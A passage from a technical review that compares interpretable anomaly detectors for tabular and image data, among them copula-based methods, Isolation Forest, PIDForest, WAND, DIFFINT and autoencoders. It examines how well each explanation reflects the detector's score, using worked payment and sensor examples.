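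They also analysed 245 cars from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*. Price contributed most to the distances of two sports cars, the Bugatti Veyron and the Pagani Huayra. Relative to predicted values, the Pagani also had a high share for weight and a high score for the weight and price pair, because it weighs only 1,350 kg, against 1,990 kg for the Bugatti. For a third car, the explanation pointed to an acceleration time of zero, which was a data error.

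The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal records form one cloud around the mean and that features are related linearly, so it can miss anomalies when the data has another shape. If normal records form a ring, for example, a record at its empty centre has a distance of zero, and Quantiles also gives it a score of zero.

### Copulas built from pairs

Copulas can describe more kinds of dependence. Sklar's theorem, which guarantees a copula for every joint distribution, adds that there is only one if the features are continuous. Conversely, any copula combined with any single-feature distributions gives a valid joint distribution, so an analyst can model the features and their dependence separately. In terms of densities, the joint distribution is the product

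f(x₁, …, x_d) = c(u₁, …, u_d) · f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d)

where uⱼ is the left tail probability of feature j and fⱼ is its density. The copula density c compares how common a combination is with how common it would be if the features were independent. Payment A's combination is 6.7 times as common as under independence, while payment B's is about 270 million times rarer. COPOD's approximation amounts to setting c to 1 everywhere.

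A single formula for the dependence among many features is usually too rigid. Vine copulas build it from pair-copulas, which each join two features. Take a payment's fee (1), amount (2) and insurance charge (3). Their joint copula density is the product

c₁₂(u₁, u₂) · c₂₃(u₂, u₃) · c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂)

The first two factors describe how the fee and the insurance charge each depend on the amount. The third describes any remaining dependence between the two charges among payments of the same amount. Its inputs are u₁|₂, the share of those payments with the same or a lower fee, and u₃|₂, the share with the same or a lower insurance charge. If the two charges are related only through the amount, the third factor is 1.

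A D-vine puts the features in a line. Its first level, called a tree, joins neighbours. The second joins features two places apart, given the one between them, and later trees join features further apart, given all those between them. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pair-copulas, and each can come from a different family. The Gumbel family, for example, suits features that tend to reach very high values together, and the Clayton family suits those that tend to reach very low values together.

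### An earlier detector with fewer pairs

Horváth, Kovács and colleagues (2019) took a simpler approach in *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data*. They wanted to monitor a mobile phone network using 54 performance counters and 1.5 million hourly observations. A full vine would need 1,431 pair-copulas. They kept 53 by choosing the tree that connects all the counters through the most informative pairs and dropping every conditional pair.

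For each pair, they fit the two single-feature distributions and a copula, then simulate points from the fitted model. The pair's anomaly score is the share of simulated points that lie in denser regions than the observed point. A score above 0.996 means that fewer than 0.4% of simulated points lie in regions as sparse as the observed point's. An "anomaly tree" shows the counters as dots and colours the line between each pair by its score.

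In one example from Horváth and colleagues, the highlighted pairs suggested a problem with the radio channel, possibly the antenna. In another, channel quality was good but users' data speeds were low, and other unusual pairs pointed to poorly chosen settings. Horváth and colleagues state that network operators confirmed their findings, but also that reading the trees requires deep knowledge of the field, so an engineer still had to make the diagnosis from the highlighted pairs.

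To test the scores, they generated a million records from a known distribution with five features. Their scores followed the true densities more closely than the scores from five other detectors, with a rank correlation of −0.63, against −0.59 for the next best and −0.38 for an autoencoder. The correlations are negative because rarer records should score higher. The data contained no labelled anomalies, so the test measured how well the method estimates density. The method also handles missing values, which matters because only 66,000 of the network observations were complete, but it can't use categories such as the type of shop.

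### The differentiable D-vine detector

*Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, by researchers at the University of Trieste and the company Idrostudi, restores the conditional pairs. The difficulty is choosing a family for each one. With five features, ten pairs and six candidate families, there are about 60 million combinations for a single ordering of the features. The usual procedure picks the best family for one pair at a time, although an early choice affects the inputs to all later ones. The researchers search more widely:

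1. They convert each feature to a scale from 0 to 1 and put strongly dependent features next to each other.
2. For each pair in the first tree, they fit all six families. If a statistical test can't separate the best from the others, they keep up to four.
3. They combine these choices into candidate vines, keep the eight that fit best, and repeat the process for the next tree.
4. They adjust all parameters of the surviving vines together and select the vine with the best fit.

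When labelled anomalies are available for training, the fitting also penalises vines that make those anomalies look likely.

A pair's raw score is −ln c, the negative logarithm of its copula density. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, payment A would get −1.9 and payment B 19.4. The detector then subtracts the pair's median score among normal training records and divides by the typical deviation from that median, which makes scores comparable across pairs. A record's anomaly score is the average of its κ highest pair scores, where the user chooses κ. The explanation is the list of pair scores, so it comes directly from the calculation.

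Because the score uses only copula densities, it does not flag values that are extreme but consistent with each other. With the same correlation, a payment three standard deviations above the mean on both features has a raw score of −5.1, lower than the −0.8 of a payment at the mean on both. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9.5, above the alert threshold. A bank that also wants to catch very large payments would need a second detector for single features. Horváth and colleagues' tree includes the single-feature distributions, but one extreme value can then raise the score of every pair that contains it.

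The researchers turn the score into a decision with conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from labelled calibration records. They find one threshold that about 90% of the normal records stay below and another that about 90% of the anomalous ones exceed. A new record can receive the label "normal", "anomalous", both or neither. For each class, the correct label is included at least 90% of the time, provided that new records resemble the calibration records of their class. A new type of fraud would break this condition. The method also needs labelled anomalies, which many banks lack. The guarantee covers the labels but not the explanation.

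They tested the detector on Wilt, a dataset of satellite images in which diseased trees are the anomalies, and on readings from four sensors in an Italian sewerage network.

| Test records | Number | Correct label included | Only the correct label | Only the wrong label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt, normal | 228 | 90.4% | 151 | 22 | 55 |
| Wilt, anomalous | 77 | 93.5% | 67 | 5 | 5 |
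| Sewerage, normal | 256 | 91.8% | 191 | 21 | 44 |
| Sewerage, anomalous | 335 | 90.4% | 273 | 32 | 30 |

The guarantee held, but most alerts can still be false when anomalies are rare. About 5% of all Wilt records are anomalous, compared with a quarter of these test records. At the 5% rate, 1,000 records would produce about 46 correct alerts and 91 false ones, counting only records whose only label was "anomalous". The study did not compare the detector with any other, so its relative accuracy is unknown.

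The sewerage data give a better test of the explanations, because the researchers knew which sensor was faulty. Its readings stayed within the ordinary range but stopped following those of the other three. Three pairs of sensors had clearly raised scores. Two of these pairs, in the first tree, join the faulty sensor to its neighbours in the ordering, so an engineer could see that it was common to both. The third pair joins two healthy sensors, given the readings of the other two, including the faulty one, so an engineer who relied on that pair alone would inspect the wrong equipment.

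The user's choice of κ also matters. The researchers used 2 for Wilt and 3 for the sewerage data, which is the number of pairs that clearly separated normal records from anomalies in each dataset. A user without labels would not know this number.

### Predicting each feature from the others

Dependency-based detection predicts each feature of a record from the others, without fully modeling the joint distribution, and treats large prediction errors as signs of an anomaly. *Dependency-based Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates this with two people who both weigh 100 kg, one 200 cm tall and the other 162 cm. A detector that looks for isolated records may flag the taller person, because few people are that tall, whereas one that predicts weight from height flags the shorter person, whose body mass index of 38 indicates obesity.

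The study's framework, DepAD, first selects predictors for each feature, preferably the feature's Markov blanket, which is the smallest set of other features that makes all the rest irrelevant for predicting it. It then trains a prediction model for each feature. Finally, it puts the prediction errors on a common scale and combines them, for example by adding up those above a threshold.

For payment B, a linear version would predict an amount of −1.35 from the fee and a fee of 1.35 from the amount. Both predictions are wrong by 2.85, or 6.5 times the usual error. The blame is again equal, but the explanation is easier to use because an investigator can see that a payment of this size should have had a fee of 1.35 but had one of −1.5. The approach also catches the suspicious average fee on a very large payment, which received no blame under the Mahalanobis split. However, one wrong value can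 spoil the predictions of every feature that relies on it. For example, a mistyped amount could make the fee, the insurance charge and the tax all look wrong.

The researchers tried 125 combinations of techniques on 32 datasets and compared two of the best with nine other detectors. In ROC-AUC, the two were significantly better than seven of the nine, but not than Isolation Forest or a weighted nearest-neighbour method. The results slightly favoured the nearest-neighbour method over the two. These tests don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the two consistently outperform the benchmarks. The two also had an advantage because the researchers chose them for their results on the same 32 datasets.

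Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) update the approach in *uLEAD-TabPFN*. Their predictor is TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had already trained on many artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table from a set of example records, here up to 500 normal ones, without further training. The detector first converts the original features into new variables, called latent dimensions, and predicts those instead. Each latent dimension is a weighted sum of all the features, and the detector learns weights that make the latent dimensions of normal records easy to predict from each other. A small network estimates the usual size of each dimension's prediction error in similar circumstances, and the anomaly score is the average squared error relative to that estimate.

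With inlier-only training on 57 datasets, uLEAD-TabPFN had the highest mean ROC-AUC of the compared methods on datasets with more than 20 features, but ranked seventh on those with fewer. It was much less accurate when its errors referred to features that a person would recognise. On datasets with up to 100 features, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.83 with latent dimensions and 0.72 when TabPFN predicted the original features directly. On Wilt, the figures were 0.975 and 0.47.

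Lu and colleagues argue that the detector still provides "faithful feature-level attribution without post-hoc explanation", because the weighted sums let them trace errors back to the original features. On Wilt, the errors trace mainly to variation in brightness and to near-infrared reflectance. However, the weights show only how the features form a latent dimension. The expected value of that dimension comes from TabPFN, a large neural network that nobody can follow step by step. An analyst can learn that a latent value was unexpected and which features went into it, but not why the network predicted a different value.

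### How much there is to read

These explanations differ in length and in what a reader needs to know to understand them. The table compares them for five features, as in Wilt, and for 54, as in the mobile network.

| Explanation | Entries for 5 features | Entries for 54 features | What the reader must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis shares | 5 | 54 | The baseline, and why a faulty value can have a share of zero |
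| Mahalanobis pair scores | 10 | 1,431 | How the two features normally vary together |
| Copula tree | 4 | 53 | Which combinations of the two features are common |
| D-vine pair scores | 10 | 1,431 | The same, often with other features held fixed |
| DepAD errors | 5 | 54 | Which features predict which |
| uLEAD-TabPFN errors | 5 | 54 | How each latent dimension mixes all the features |

Software can shorten any of these lists by showing only the highest entries, but the entries also become harder to read as the number of features grows. In a D-vine with five features, six of the ten pairs are conditional, and the last depends on three other features. With 54 features, 1,378 of the 1,431 pairs are conditional, and the last describes how two counters relate when the other 52 are held fixed. Few engineers could judge whether such a relationship looks wrong. Horváth and colleagues avoid the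 problem by leaving out conditional pairs, but this can hide anomalies. In the Wilt dataset, one of the two pairs that revealed the diseased trees was conditional.

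## Trees, intervals and networks designed to be readable

An investigator can read PyOD's ECOD score as a list with one term per feature. Detectors built from trees, boxes or neural networks offer no such list, so their readability depends on whether the investigator could recompute the score from what the detector displays, and whether the steps of that calculation reveal anything about the payment. A detector can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

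### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest scores a record by how quickly random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. An anomaly has few close neighbours, so a few cuts are usually enough. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of ψ records for each tree. Typical settings are 100 trees and 256 records per tree.
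2. Choose a feature at random and a random threshold for it. Records below the threshold go to the left and the others to the right.
3. Keep splitting each group until every record is alone or the tree is log₂ ψ levels deep, which is 8 levels for 256 records.
4. Send the record through all the trees and average the number of splits it passes.

If h̄ is that average, the score is

Score = 2^(−h̄ / c(ψ)), with c(ψ) = 2H(ψ − 1) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ

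where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 256 records, c is about 10.2. A payment that passes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, and one that passes 8 scores 0.58.

Each tree is easy to read. A payment's path through one might be "amount above 310 euros, time before 14:00, fee below 9 euros". But the algorithm picked all three conditions at random, so perhaps only the amount was unusual. A hundred trees produce up to 800 such conditions for one payment, and the score averages over all the trees, so no single path explains it. Carletti and colleagues point out that random forests, which also combine many trees, at least choose each split by a criterion.

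They therefore treat Isolation Forest as a detector that needs a post-hoc explanation, rather than design a readable one, which they expected to be less accurate. Local-DIFFI, the version of their method for single records, gives more credit to features on shorter paths. According to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021), the credit for a path of h splits is 1/h − 1/h_max, where h_max is the greatest depth. With a maximum depth of 8, the credit is 0.375 for a path of two splits and zero for a path of eight. A feature's importance is its total credit divided by the number of times it appeared. A feature that was on a short path by accident gets the same credit as the one that isolated the payment, so the method depends on such accidents averaging out.

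In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) tested a simpler way to read trees, which counts the features on each path and gives more weight to splits near the top. It ranked the truly responsible features no better than chance.

### PIDForest and sparse boxes

Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019) argue in *PIDForest* that Isolation Forest defines an anomaly only by its own output, so an explanation has nothing else to refer to. They instead start with a definition and then look for an algorithm.

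Their example is a table of all the animals on Earth. To point out a white elephant, it is enough to give the species and the colour, which leaves about fifty candidates. The same two facts about a white rabbit leave tens of millions. An anomaly is thus a record that a short description almost singles out. For numerical features, the description is a box, meaning a range for each of a few features, and its sparsity is

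sparsity = volume of the box / number of records in it

Each feature is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A record's ideal score is the sparsity of the sparsest box that contains it.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments, and only one of them is both in the top 40% of the range of amounts and made between midnight and 6 a.m. These two conditions define a box with a volume of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. If payments were spread evenly, the box would contain 100 of them, but it contains one. An investigator can understand this reason and check it by counting. The definition also covers records that the tail-based detectors miss, such as the 80-euro payment at the coffee shop or the point in the middle of a ring.

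Nobody knows how to find the sparsest box efficiently, so PIDForest approximates it with trees. At each node, it picks the feature and thresholds that make the sparsity of the resulting boxes vary most, which separates crowded regions from empty ones. In the experiments, it built 50 trees, each from 100 records and with at most ten levels. Every tree places a new record in one box, and the record's score is the 75th percentile of its 50 boxes' sparsities.

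The choice of splits matters most when many features are irrelevant. Isolation Forest finds a white elephant only if it happens to split on both species and colour, because there are plenty of elephants and plenty of white animals. Gopalan and colleagues added 50 columns of random numbers to two datasets with six features each:

| ROC-AUC | Isolation Forest | PIDForest |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 0.862 | 0.840 |
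| Mammography with random columns | 0.722 | 0.829 |
| Thyroid | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Thyroid with random columns | 0.641 | 0.751 |

A user of PIDForest can look up the box at the 75th percentile, which has at most ten conditions. About a dozen of the other trees will put the payment in even sparser boxes, perhaps defined by other features, so the displayed box is one of several valid reasons. The box's record count comes from a sample of 100 records, so it is worth recounting on the full data.

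The volume is harder to interpret because it changes if an analyst replaces amounts with their logarithms, though not if the bank converts euros to cents. Most amounts are small, so on the original scale nearly the whole range is almost empty and many moderately large payments look isolated. Taking logarithms spreads the payments more evenly and can change which of them are anomalous. It does not change the tail shares in COPOD and ECOD.

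### DIAD

Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection*, combine sparsity with an additive score. Their detector, DIAD, also consists of trees, but each tree may use at most two features. The sum of all the trees is therefore a sum of terms for single features and for pairs:

Score = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ>ⱼ₎ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each of DIAD's single-feature terms can be drawn exactly as a curve, and each pair term as a coloured map. In Chang and colleagues' example, blood pressure in a hospital's data ranges from 0 to 400. Values of 300 or more take up a quarter of that range but occur in fewer than 0.1% of patients, so their sparsity, defined here as volume divided by the share of the data, is above 250. DIAD rescales these numbers, so its curves show which values are more anomalous but no longer give the ratio. Training on five labelled anomalies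 raised its ROC-AUC from 0.871 to 0.894, but after such training the height of a curve no longer reflects sparsity alone. A payment with eight features requires reading up to 8 curves and 28 maps, and DIAD still cannot detect anomalies that show only in three features together.

### WAND and its witnesses

Diop's own detector, WAND, looks for directions along which a record lies far from the others. A direction is a set of weights, one per feature, and a record's position along it is the weighted sum of its features. For example, "amount minus fee" is a direction. A direction along which a record is extreme is called a witness for that record.

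WAND draws 1,024 directions at random and adds one for each single feature. Along each direction, it computes the position z of every record and the distance

r = |z − median| / MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the records from their median. It then subtracts a baseline, which is meant to be the distance that the most extreme of n ordinary records would reach:

excess = max(0, r − b), with b = √(2 ln n) + ln 2 / √(2 ln n)

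For 1,000 records, b is 3.9. In the example of the two payments, standardised amount and fee have a correlation of 0.9, and A is at (1.5, 1.5) and B at (1.5, −1.5). Along "amount minus fee", B has a distance of 9.9, an excess of 6.0 over b. About 31% of all directions in the plane are witnesses for B. A's distance is at most 2.3 in any direction. With normally distributed data, a record's largest distance over all directions is proportional to its Mahalanobis distance, so WAND can catch the kind of anomaly that ECOD misses.

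The baseline is lower than intended. In normally distributed data, 3.9 MADs equal only 2.6 standard deviations, and eight or nine of every 1,000 ordinary payments lie further out than that along any given direction, so a small excess over the baseline is weak evidence.

WAND reduces this problem when it combines the directions. It generates artificial normal data with the same covariances as the real data and measures how large the biggest excess in a direction usually gets. Directions in the real data that don't clearly exceed this level get no weight, and the others get more weight the further they exceed it. A record's score is the weighted average of its excesses. WAND computes this score separately for random directions and single features, rescales both results to a maximum of 1, and adds a quarter of the single-feature result to the random-direction result. It replaces the excess with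 a measure based on the gaps between neighbouring records where that measure is larger, which helps when the data has several peaks.

The user sees a percentage for each feature and whether its value is too high or too low. The percentages are proportional to

aⱼ = Σₖ γₖ · |uₖⱼ| · |xⱼ − mⱼ|

where γₖ is the contribution of direction k to the record's score, uₖⱼ is the weight of feature j in that direction, and mⱼ is the feature's median. The sum uses only numbers that WAND has already computed for the score.

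For payment B, WAND gives amount and fee half each along "amount minus fee", which is reasonable. But a feature at its median always gets zero, so WAND, like the Mahalanobis shares, never attributes an anomaly to the fee when a very large payment has a median fee. Diop's alternative formula, based on gradients, has the same fault.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also assign blame to a feature that makes a payment less extreme. A payment at (4, 1) is as extreme along "amount minus fee" as B. Its fee of 1 makes it less extreme than a fee of 0 would, yet the formula gives the fee 20% of the blame. Diop describes the witnesses as the explanation, and they are part of the calculation. The percentages, however, come from a separate rule that summarizes the witnesses, and they don't add up to the score as ECOD's terms do.

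Users will mostly depend on that summary. "Amount minus fee" is easy to understand, but a random direction in data with 54 features gives some weight to all 54, typically about 0.14, positive or negative. Diop proves that a large enough set of random directions will include a witness for every anomaly that is sufficiently far out. The number needed does not depend on the number of records, but the guarantee weakens quickly as features are added.

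Diop demonstrated WAND on bird pictures, describing each bird by 312 named attributes, such as bill length, and treating sparrows as normal. WAND gave the highest scores to the 15 pelicans, frigatebirds, mallards and hummingbirds, and bill length was the main reason for 14 of them. Bill length is a plausible reason, but the attributes describe species rather than individual birds, so there are far fewer than 15 independent cases. On breast-cancer data, the main features for malignant samples were measures of size and concavity, which doctors recognise as signs of malignancy.

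### DIFFINT: intervals inside an autoencoder

Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, try to make an autoencoder readable. The numbers in an ordinary autoencoder's compressed code mean nothing to a person. In their detector, DIFFINT, the code shows how well a record fits each of 200 boxes, called units, which have an interval for every feature.

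DIFFINT first rescales each feature to run from −1 to 1. Training requires boundaries that can move gradually, so the intervals have soft edges. The membership of a value x in an interval from a to b is

I(x) = σ((x − a)/τ) · σ((b − x)/τ)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and τ is 0.1. For an interval from −0.7 to 0.5, the membership is 0.99 at 0, 0.5 at the upper edge, 0.12 at 0.7 and 0.02 at 0.9. A unit's fit is the product of its memberships over all features.

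DIFFINT then divides each unit's fit by the total for all units, so each value in the code is relative to the other units' fits. Suppose there are only two units, and an ordinary payment fits them at 0.8 and 0.2, giving the code (0.8, 0.2). A payment far outside both boxes might fit them at 0.0008 and 0.0002, and it gets the same code. The second payment therefore can't be identified as anomalous from its code alone.

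The decoder, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, turns the code back into a record. DIFFINT trains it together with the intervals, using only normal records. From the code (0.8, 0.2), the decoder produces something close to the ordinary payment. The other payment gets the same reconstruction but looks very different from it, so its error is large. The anomaly score is the average absolute error over all features. Diop and Plantevit report that this score achieved the best average rank among 23 detectors, although its lead over the next six was not statistically significant.

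### Ranking the intervals without labels

With 200 units, a user needs to know which intervals to look at. Diop and Plantevit rank them by a label-free importance (LFI):

LFI = support × (1 − half-width / 2) × stability

Support is the average membership of normal records, and stability is how little the interval changes when training is repeated. The middle factor should favour narrow intervals, but it is still 0.5 for an interval that covers the whole range from −1 to 1, which has a half-width of 1. Such an interval excludes nothing, yet its support is close to 1. With full stability, its LFI is almost 0.5, while a much more informative interval with a half-width of 0.4 and a support of 0.6 gets only 0.48.

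LFI also describes the whole detector, so it is the same for every payment. To explain a single alert, Diop and Plantevit refer the user to the intervals that the record violates.

### Do the explanation and the score share one mechanism?

Diop and Plantevit argue that DIFFINT avoids the gap between detector and explanation that affects post-hoc methods, because "the explanation and the score share one mechanism". A violated interval reduces its unit's weight, which changes the reconstruction that the score depends on.

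The intervals determine the code, but the score also depends on how the decoder reconstructs the payment from that code, and the decoder is no easier to follow than other neural networks. Suppose two units fit a payment equally well but have different upper limits for the amount, 0.5 and 0.6. If the amount rises to 0.9, it violates both limits, but it exceeds the second by less, so the second unit's share of the code rises from a half to nearly three quarters. If the decoder has learned to associate that unit with high fees, the reconstructed fee rises too. The payment's ordinary fee then adds to the anomaly score, although it violates no interval.

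An investigator could therefore get two different lists for the same payment, one of violated intervals and one of features with large errors. Only the errors add up to the score. LFI is even less directly related to the score because none of its three factors involves the decoder, so replacing the decoder would change every score but no LFI value. There is still a connection in practice. When Diop and Plantevit pushed normal records across the boundaries of the top-ranked features, in 69% of cases the score rose more than it did for random features.

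DIFFINT's intervals are also less informative than the term suggests. On five datasets, the intervals that excluded some normal records covered 70% of the feature's range on average. Intervals cover about 69% when training starts, so the average is no evidence that training narrowed them around the normal data. The leading units constrained 17 of 20 features on average. If the rest are similar, 200 units would contain more than 3,000 conditions. Diop and Plantevit therefore call the intervals "candidate constraints" and show only a few at a time.

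Wide intervals also limit what DIFFINT can detect. In theory, many small boxes along a diagonal could describe payments whose fee rises with the amount, and payment B would fall outside all of them. Boxes that cover most of the range in both features are too wide to follow the diagonal, and Diop and Plantevit acknowledge that anomalies visible only in combinations of features are a blind spot.

### What the certificate costs

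One variant of DIFFINT guarantees a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any record that lies beyond all the units' intervals on every feature they constrain. The variant limits how strongly each decoder layer can amplify a change in its input, so similar codes must produce similar reconstructions. The code of such a record is close to one fixed code, so its reconstruction is close to one fixed reconstruction. Its error is therefore at least its distance from that fixed reconstruction, minus a small allowance.

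On six datasets, this lowered the mean ROC-AUC from 0.908 to 0.851. The loss was 0.010 on Pima, a diabetes dataset, but 0.147 on Glass. The share of anomalies the guarantee covers also varied. All the anomalies in the Glass test data violated every constrained feature of at least one unit, but only 10% of those in Ionosphere did, and none in Cardio, a dataset of fetal heart recordings where each unit constrains about 18 features. The promised minimum error held for every record Diop and Plantevit checked outside the boxes, including those for which the theorem did not require it. The guarantee ensures a high score for some anomalies, but it does not make the decoder easier to follow.

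### Training data and scaling

DIFFINT needs training records known to be normal. Diop and Plantevit tested the effect of breaking this requirement by mixing anomalies into the training data of seven small datasets.

| Anomalies in the training data | Mean ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC on Wine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.833 | 0.950 |
| 5% | 0.751 | 0.659 |
| 10% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| 20% | 0.720 | 0.624 |

Almost three quarters of the decline, which they call graceful, happens with the first 5% of contamination. If a bank trained DIFFINT on last year's unchecked payments, the detector could lose much of its accuracy even if only a small share of those payments were fraudulent.

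Scaling also matters, since the mean ROC-AUC on the same datasets was 0.805 without it. The method scales each feature by its smallest and largest training values, which causes problems for payment amounts. If the largest training payment was 100,000 euros, a payment of 5,000 euros is only 0.1 above the bottom of the scale. An interval's edge fades over about that distance, so the detector can hardly separate 50 euros from 5,000. Diop and Plantevit list such features as an untested limitation.

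The number of units seems to matter less. On three datasets, accuracy stopped improving well below 200 units, so a bank could probably use fewer and have less to read.

### Networks for images

Single pixels mean little to a person, so readable detectors for images usually show where an anomaly is. FCDD, which Liznerski and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a one-class network, which learns to enclose normal examples in a small region and flags whatever falls outside. As Chang and colleagues describe it, each output unit corresponds to one area of the input image. The outputs, arranged by position, form a heat map, so no second method is needed. An inspector can see which part of a product raised the score, but not why that part raised it. Chang and colleagues add that such maps explain one image at a time and, unlike DIAD's curves, give no overview of the detector's behaviour.

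*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretable" in a narrower sense. Its network, IMD-AD, converts each record into a point and learns a sphere around the normal points, with known anomalies kept at a distance outside it. The paper shows that the weights of the last layer are −2 times the sphere's centre and that the layer's remaining constant gives the radius, so a user can read the boundary directly from the network. But the centre's coordinates are in a space constructed by the network and correspond to no pixel or feature. The paper's clear pictures of circles around normal data come from networks limited to two such coordinates, and its heat maps come from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients. Training also requires labelled anomalies, and the experiments used 10% of those available.

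### How much a reader can check

The table starts with the designs whose scores a reader can recompute most fully.

| Design | What a reader can check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| DIAD | Every term of the score | Nothing in the score itself, but there may be many pair maps |
| PIDForest | The volume and contents of the box that sets the score | Whether a sparser box exists |
| WAND | How extreme the record is along any one witness | The full average over more than 1,000 directions, except by software |
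| Isolation Forest | Each of up to 800 comparisons | Which of them matter |
| DIFFINT | The intervals and the resulting code | How the decoder turns the code into a record |
| FCDD | Which area of the image raised the score | What is unusual about that area |
| IMD-AD | The distance from the centre of the sphere | How the network produced the point, and what its coordinates mean |

A detector can be easier to follow without being more useful. A reader could check all 800 comparisons in Isolation Forest and still not know whether to question the amount or the fee. A reader can follow almost none of FCDD's computation, but its heat map at least shows an inspector where to look.

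## Autoencoders and explanations read from reconstruction errors

An autoencoder's anomaly score is a sum of reconstruction errors, one per feature, so explaining the score needs no extra computation. Analysts treat the features that the network reproduced badly as the reason for the alert. Whether this makes the autoencoder an inherently interpretable detector depends on what analysts can infer about a record from a large error.

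### From compression to a score

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a record's n features into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into n features. The narrow layer between them is the bottleneck. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use the standard formula for the reconstruction error:

Error = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

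Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, x̂ⱼ is the network's reproduction of it, and the difference between them is the residual. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to minimize the average error on the training records. After training, the same formula gives each new record its anomaly score.

The bottleneck forces the network to exploit regularities in the data. If a bank's fees can always be calculated from the payment amount, the code only has to store the amount, and the decoder can work out the fee. The code cannot accurately represent a payment that breaks this rule, so its reconstruction error is large. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) uses the same reasoning to find unusual stars, but warns that the network also learns instrument effects and traces of the Earth's atmosphere if they are common in the training spectra.

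ECOD can rank the two payments from the earlier example, where amounts and fees are correlated, in the wrong order. A linear autoencoder with a single number as its code reproduces each payment as the nearest point on the line where amount equals fee. Payment A, at (1.5, 1.5), is on the line, so its error is zero. Payment B, at (1.5, −1.5), becomes (0, 0) and has an error of 2.25, so the autoencoder correctly ranks B as more anomalous.

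### A readable sum of unreadable terms

An investigator can check the last step of the calculation by subtracting each reproduced value from the actual one, squaring the differences and averaging them. The reproduced values suggest what the fee should have been, but, as with DIFFINT's decoder, nobody can follow how the network arrived at them.

An autoencoder's term for the fee, unlike ECOD's, depends on every other feature too, because all the features influence the code. Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* that a large error on one feature may therefore stem from another. The autoencoder's score is exactly the sum of its terms, but those terms do not measure what each feature contributed to the anomaly.

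With images and time series, the residuals form a map. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026) applies an autoencoder to images of how strongly a machine vibrates at each frequency over time. In its examples, the maps for normal operation show only minor, unstructured differences, while those for anomalous vibration show clear patterns, strongest at frequencies with irregular oscillations. Such a map shows an engineer where the autoencoder failed to reproduce the input, which is not necessarily where the fault is.

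### How errors spread to other features

Suppose three thermometers in the same tank always agree, and each reading is the difference from the usual temperature. Normal records then lie on the line where all three features are equal, and a linear autoencoder projects every record onto that line. If the first thermometer breaks and reads 3 degrees too high, the record is (3, 0, 0). The nearest point on the line is (1, 1, 1), so the squared residuals are 4, 1 and 1. An explanation based on these residuals attributes a third of the anomaly to the two working thermometers.

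The amount of spreading depends on the number of features and on their scale:

| Thermometers | Record | Reproduction | Squared residuals | Blame on working thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, same unit | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 4, 1, 1 | 33% |
| Two, same unit | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25, 2.25 | 50% |
| Three, the first in a unit one third as large | (11, 0, 0) | (9, 3, 3) | 4, 9, 9 | 82% |

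In the last row, each working thermometer has a larger error than the broken one. Putting all features on the same scale would fix this case, but not the first two.

With only two thermometers, flagging both equally is reasonable, because the readings do not show which one is wrong. Flagging both can even be an advantage when a very large payment has an average fee. The Mahalanobis shares flag only the amount, whereas the residuals flag both the amount and the fee and so alert an investigator to possible tampering with the fee. With three thermometers, however, the two that agree show which one is broken, but the residuals still flag all three.

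For linear autoencoders, the spreading follows a simple rule. Let b be the fraction of a change in a feature that the autoencoder copies into its reproduction of that feature. In the first row of the table, the reading rises by 3 and its reproduction by 1, so b is 1/3. If a record would otherwise have no error, a fault of size a in this feature produces

- a total squared error of a²(1 − b),
- of which a²(1 − b)² falls on the faulty feature.

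The other features therefore get a share equal to b. The values of b for all features add up to the number of values in the code, so a wider bottleneck spreads more of the error to other features. It also reduces the total error, which makes the fault harder to detect. If the bottleneck is very narrow, however, the network reproduces normal records badly too.

Takeishi measured the effect with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and projects records onto the first few. A fully trained linear autoencoder makes the same projection. The data described cars by 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size, which PCA reduced to a code of eight numbers. By the rule above, on average 8/11 (73%) of the squared error from a single faulty value would fall on other features.

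In each trial, Takeishi changed one feature of one car to that feature's highest value in the test data. The altered feature had the largest residual in 31.6% of 957 trials and was among the three largest in 60.5%. When he used the lowest value instead, the figures were 27.1% and 47.1%. Random guessing would be right 9% and 27% of the time. The largest residual was therefore usually for the wrong feature. In one trial, for example, he altered the weight, but the largest residual was for engine size. No method could have identified every altered feature, because some cars already had values close to the extreme and the replacement hardly changed them.

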